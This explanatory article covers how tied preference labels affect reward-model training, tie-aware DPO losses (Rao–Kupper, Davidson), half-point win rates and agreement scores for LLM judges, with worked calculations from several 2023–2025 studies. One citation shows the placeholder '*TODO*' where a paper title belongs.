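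At GPT-3.5's 2023 tie rates, 1,000 comparisons leave 529 usable for training if the labels are rankings (47.1% ties) and 426 if they are ratings (57.4% ties). Bansal and colleagues spent $600 on about 46,500 rankings, or 1.3 cents each. If 47.1% of all these rankings were ties, only about 24,600 would be usable, at 2.4 cents each.

Some developers discard more than exact ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Meta left pairs of similar answers out of part of Llama 3's training. Qwen2's developers paired only the answers that their reward model scored highest and lowest.

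The loss doesn't strictly require this. A developer can count a tie as half a win for each answer, which gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is smallest when $\Delta = 0$, so the tie trains the reward model to give the two answers similar rewards. (An even soft label in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* has the same effect.) That is useful if the annotator found the answers about equal, which is often not the case with an order tie.

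### What dropping ties cost in 2023

Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models from Alpaca-7B, one on GPT-3.5's rankings, excluding ties, and the other on its ratings. The second learned to predict each score directly, so it could use all the ratings. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest reward. Evaluators compared these with answers from DaVinci-003, a now-obsolete OpenAI model.

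Each evaluation method favoured the reward model trained on the same kind of label. When people ranked the answers, a random Alpaca answer had a win rate of 33.9%, compared with 39.2% for answers picked by the ratings model and 45.1% for those picked by the rankings model, even though the rankings model had lost nearly half its data. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model did slightly better, gaining 5.0 points over a random answer, compared with 4.3 for the rankings model.

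The two reward models differ in their labels and loss as well as in whether ties were included. A follow-up with RoBERTa-Large, a smaller model, comes closer to isolating the effect of ties. In one version, the researchers converted the ratings into rankings and used the pairwise loss, so they had to drop the 57.4% of pairs with equal scores. GPT-3.5 was the evaluator.

| Training data for the reward model | Win rate, ranking evaluation | Win rate, rating evaluation |
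|---|---|---|
| Rankings, ties dropped | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings converted to rankings, ties dropped | 45% | 46% |
| Ratings, every score used | 43.9% | 47.7% |

The bottom two rows use the same ratings. Without the ties, the win rate was 1.7 points lower under rating evaluation and 1.1 points higher under ranking evaluation. With 553 instructions, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so these differences are not evidence that dropping ties lowers the win rate. The converted ratings still did better than the rankings under rating evaluation and worse under ranking evaluation, so the choice of loss can't explain why each kind of label does better under its own kind of evaluation.

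Dropping tied pairs may lose little information, because an answer that ties in one pair can still appear in another. In the earlier example of four 6s and a 5, the six tied pairs drop out, but in each of the other four pairs a 6 beats the 5. Training loses only the information that the four 6s were level. But if all five answers get a 6, the whole instruction drops out.

### Two formulas with room for ties

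Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties long before reward models existed. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences, so they call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold $\alpha$. Write $\lambda_i = e^{r_i}$ for the strength of answer $i$ and $\nu = e^{\alpha}$. Then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1+\nu\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\nu\lambda_1)}.$$

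Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio of wins to losses to stay at $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, as in Bradley–Terry, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}.$$

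In both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, a larger $\nu$ means more ties. Chen and colleagues set it to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, which makes two equally good answers tie half the time. As the gap in reward grows, ties become rarer more quickly under Rao–Kupper than under Davidson.

| Probability of a tie | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu=3$ | 50% | 42% | 25% | 5% |
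| Davidson, $\nu=1$ | 50% | 47% | 39% | 21% |

The Rao–Kupper formula is the two-cutoff model that Maia Polo and colleagues use, with the cutoffs at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so it is a natural description of chosen ties. Davidson's formula happens to fit order ties. In the earlier model of a judge with a quality gap $d$ and a position bias $b$, wins for A, wins for B and ties occur in the proportions $e^{d} : e^{-d} : e^{b}+e^{-b}$. This is Davidson's formula with a reward gap of $2d$ and $\nu = (e^{b}+e^{-b})/2$, so a more biased judge requires a larger $\nu$.

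*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proved that the learned gap is too small when a developer forces annotators to choose between answers they would sometimes call tied, then fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to their choices. The proof assumes that Rao–Kupper describes the annotators and that they pick at random when they would rather call a tie. Suppose the true gap is 2, with $\nu=3$. The better answer wins outright 71.1% of the time and gets half of the 24.6% that would be ties, for a total of 83.4%. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of only 1.61 gives the same win rate.

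Dropping the ties has the opposite effect under the same assumptions. The better answer wins 71.1% of comparisons and loses 4.3%, and that ratio of wins to losses implies a gap of 2.80. The next table gives the gap that a reward model would learn from unlimited data, calculated from the formulas.

| Treatment of ties, true gap 2 | If Rao–Kupper is right | If Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Random winner, or half a win each | 1.61 | 1.00 |
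| Dropped | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Included with the correct formula | 2.00 | 2.00 |

None of these errors changes which answer gets the higher reward, so best-of-64 selection would work just as well. The size of the gap between rewards matters more in reinforcement learning, where training balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### Did keeping the ties help?

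Chen and colleagues put both formulas into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the original model. In the tie-aware versions, a win pushes the two answers' rewards apart and a tie pulls them together.

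For the translation tests, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence. The researchers scored these with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, and used the translations with the highest and lowest scores as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For the summarisation test, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and, for each prompt, called the pair with the smallest reward gap a tie.

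Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better answer as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. The tie-aware versions of DPO used the tied pairs without this drop in quality. At their best, they did about as well as ordinary DPO without ties, while keeping the model closer to the original.

Training on tied pairs clearly changed the rewards, however. On new tied pairs, the reward gaps of a translation model trained without ties had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version, so the model trained without ties gave very different rewards to translations of nearly equal quality. Under the Rao–Kupper rule for telling ties from wins, it also identified only 33% of tied pairs, compared with 72% for the Rao–Kupper version. However, the Rao–Kupper version identified fewer of the clear pairs, 75% compared with 87%.

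Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, report more positive results with Rao–Kupper ties in DPO. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with between 0% and 30% ties, and counted two answers as tied if they had the same quality score. In one such pair, GPT-4 had given 8.5 to both answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois, but a widely used version of the dataset lists one as preferred. The method beat ordinary DPO with Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, in predicting preferences and on MT-Bench.

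But it also beat DPO on data without ties. There, it differs from DPO only in the threshold $\alpha$, which requires a wider gap before the loss gets small. Some of the gain may therefore come from the threshold rather than from information in the ties.

Liu and colleagues also found that a tie-aware formula consistently beat Bradley–Terry on data where open language models had labelled the ties. They had no human-labelled ties to test it on, which they call their main limitation. All three papers are from 2024, and Chen's and Guo's teams used models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

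The papers don't settle whether order ties are worth keeping. Guo and colleagues used score ties, and Chen and colleagues used pairs with nearly equal automatic scores or rewards. Both kinds of pair are meant to contain answers of similar quality. Order ties from a strongly biased judge would also include many pairs of unequal answers, and a tie-aware loss would pull the rewards of those answers together.

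The Davidson formula allows for this only if $\nu$ fits the judge. For a judge with $d=1$ and no position bias, $\nu=1$ is correct and the reward model learns a gap of 2. If the same judge has a position bias of $b=2$, it ties on 71% of pairs, and the reward model learns a gap of only 0.90 if the developer leaves $\nu$ at 1 (calculated). The correct $\nu$ would be 3.76. In practice the bias differs from pair to pair, so no single value is quite right.

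### Half-points pull win rates towards 50%

Researchers often keep ties when they evaluate a finished system. Bansal and colleagues gave each side half a point for a tie. If a system wins a share $w$ of the decided comparisons and a share $t$ of all comparisons are ties, its win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-t)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The more ties there are, the closer the result is to 50%.

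| Wins among decided comparisons | No ties | 4% ties | 31% ties | 47% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 56.9% | 55.3% |

So a system can lose over 9 points just because the evaluator declares ties as often as GPT-3.5 did in 2023. The 10-point difference between the two systems shrinks to 5.3 points.

Counting each tie as half a win can change the order of systems only if their tie rates differ. A system that wins 70% of its decided comparisons but ties in 60% of all comparisons gets 58.0%, while one that wins 62% and ties in 10% gets 60.8%.

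Position bias alone can lower a good system's win rate. In the order-tie model with $d = 0.5$, the better system's win rate, counting each tie as half a win, falls from 62.2% without bias to 59.8% if $b=1$ and 55.3% if $b=2$. Its share of decided comparisons stays the same. Win rates from different judges are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also publish tie rates.

Ties also increase the number of comparisons an evaluation needs. By Lee's rule of thumb, it takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ decided comparisons to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, where $\delta = |w - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ and $w$ is the win rate among decided comparisons. If a system wins 60% of decided comparisons, the evaluation needs about 263 of them. To get that many, a researcher has to collect about 380 comparisons if 31% are ties and nearly 500 if 47% are.

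Lee dropped ties in the main analysis but also tried counting them as half-points on the Chatbot Arena votes. Among the hardest tenth of model pairs, this lowered the largest margin $\delta$ from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the estimated number of judgments needed from 186 to 300. That increase is probably too large. The estimate is proportional to $1/\delta^2$, as it would be if half-points were as noisy as wins and losses, but a tie always scores exactly one half, so ties reduce the noise as well as the margin. If the same pair of models produced both margins, the drop corresponds to about 21% ties. At that rate, a researcher would need about 236 votes with either method, of which about 186 would be decided.

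### Agreement figures depend on the rule for ties

Bansal and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's rankings with people's on 500 pairs. The reference label for each pair was the majority vote of three workers, or a random choice among the three options if the workers all disagreed. An annotator got one point for matching the reference, half a point if only one of the two labels was "equal", and nothing for picking the opposite winner. A fourth worker scored 62.7% on average and GPT-3.5 scored 60.5%, so the model looks almost as good as a person on this measure.

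An annotator who answered "equal" every time would have beaten both. Assume that 30.9% of the reference labels are ties, as in the human cross-table. This annotator would get a full point on those pairs and half a point on the other 69.1%, so the score would be

$$0.309 + 0.5 \times 0.691 \approx 0.65,$$

or about 65% (arithmetic, not a result from the study). The rule rewards ties generously because a tie never scores zero.

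It also hides part of the difference between GPT-3.5 and people. Random labels in the proportions of GPT-3.5's cross-table would have scored about 57.3%, and random labels in the human proportions would have scored 54.9%. GPT-3.5 was therefore about 3 points above chance and the fourth worker about 8, again assuming that the tie rates in the cross-tables apply here.

Other rules can change which judge looks better. The Search Arena study compared GPT-4.1, which rarely called a tie, with a method that counted supported facts and called ties far more often. The figures below, calculated from the study's counts, score both on the battles in which the visitor picked a winner.

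| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Fact counting |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as wrong | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| A tie gets half credit | 67.2% | 65.1% |
| Ties are left out | 67.6% | 69.5% |

On the same labels, GPT-4.1 leads by over 12 points under the first rule and trails by about 2 under the last. Leaving ties out inflates agreement for a judge that decides only the easy cases, while counting them as wrong penalises a judge for labelling uncertain cases "equal". Readers need the tie rate alongside the agreement figure to tell which effect is present.

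A researcher with some human labels can also adjust for differences in how readily a judge and people choose ties before comparing them. Maia Polo and colleagues first use a judge's probabilities for "A", "tie" and "B" to estimate how strongly it favours one answer. They then use the human labels to fit the cutoffs at which people would call a tie. This can produce realistic predictions of human ties even from a judge that almost never chooses one. In their tests, the adjustment brought judges' predictions closer to human labels, even without corrections for other differences, such as a bias toward long answers.

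### When more than one label is reasonable

All these rules assume that each comparison has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when that assumption fails. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. A single rater may find both readings reasonable, but most studies still make the rater pick one label.

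Suppose that 30% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 40% think it clearly isn't, and 30% would accept either label, and that a model's answers over many runs are split the same way. If the raters who would accept either label choose "toxic", 60% of the human labels are "toxic". If the model chooses "not toxic" in the same cases, only 30% of its labels are "toxic". The majority labels then contradict each other, even though the underlying judgments were split identically. Two raters with different views can also agree by chance.

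Guerdan and colleagues proposed letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable. They compared this with forced choice in 11 rating tasks and with eight commercial models, and found that forced choice could lead researchers to select a judge that performed as much as 30% worse. In the toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small seventh. When raters could mark every reasonable label, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. These models are now old, so their ranking no longer matters much, but newer judges and people could differ in the same way over how they settle unclear cases.

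The researchers also proved that nobody can recover the set of reasonable labels from forced choices alone unless the instructions tell raters how to resolve unclear cases. *BayesJudge* found the same limit for ties. One remedy in a yes-or-no task is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

Choosing a tie means "either choice is reasonable" only if the instructions define it that way. The button in the 2023 study was labelled "Equally Good/Bad", which means something different. A worker who prefers one answer for its accuracy and the other for its clarity might be willing to defend either choice without thinking the two equally good. Even with a tie option, some raters will hesitate between "A is better" and "equal". If they could mark both, a judge that chose either label would count as agreeing with them, and that pair wouldn't need half credit.
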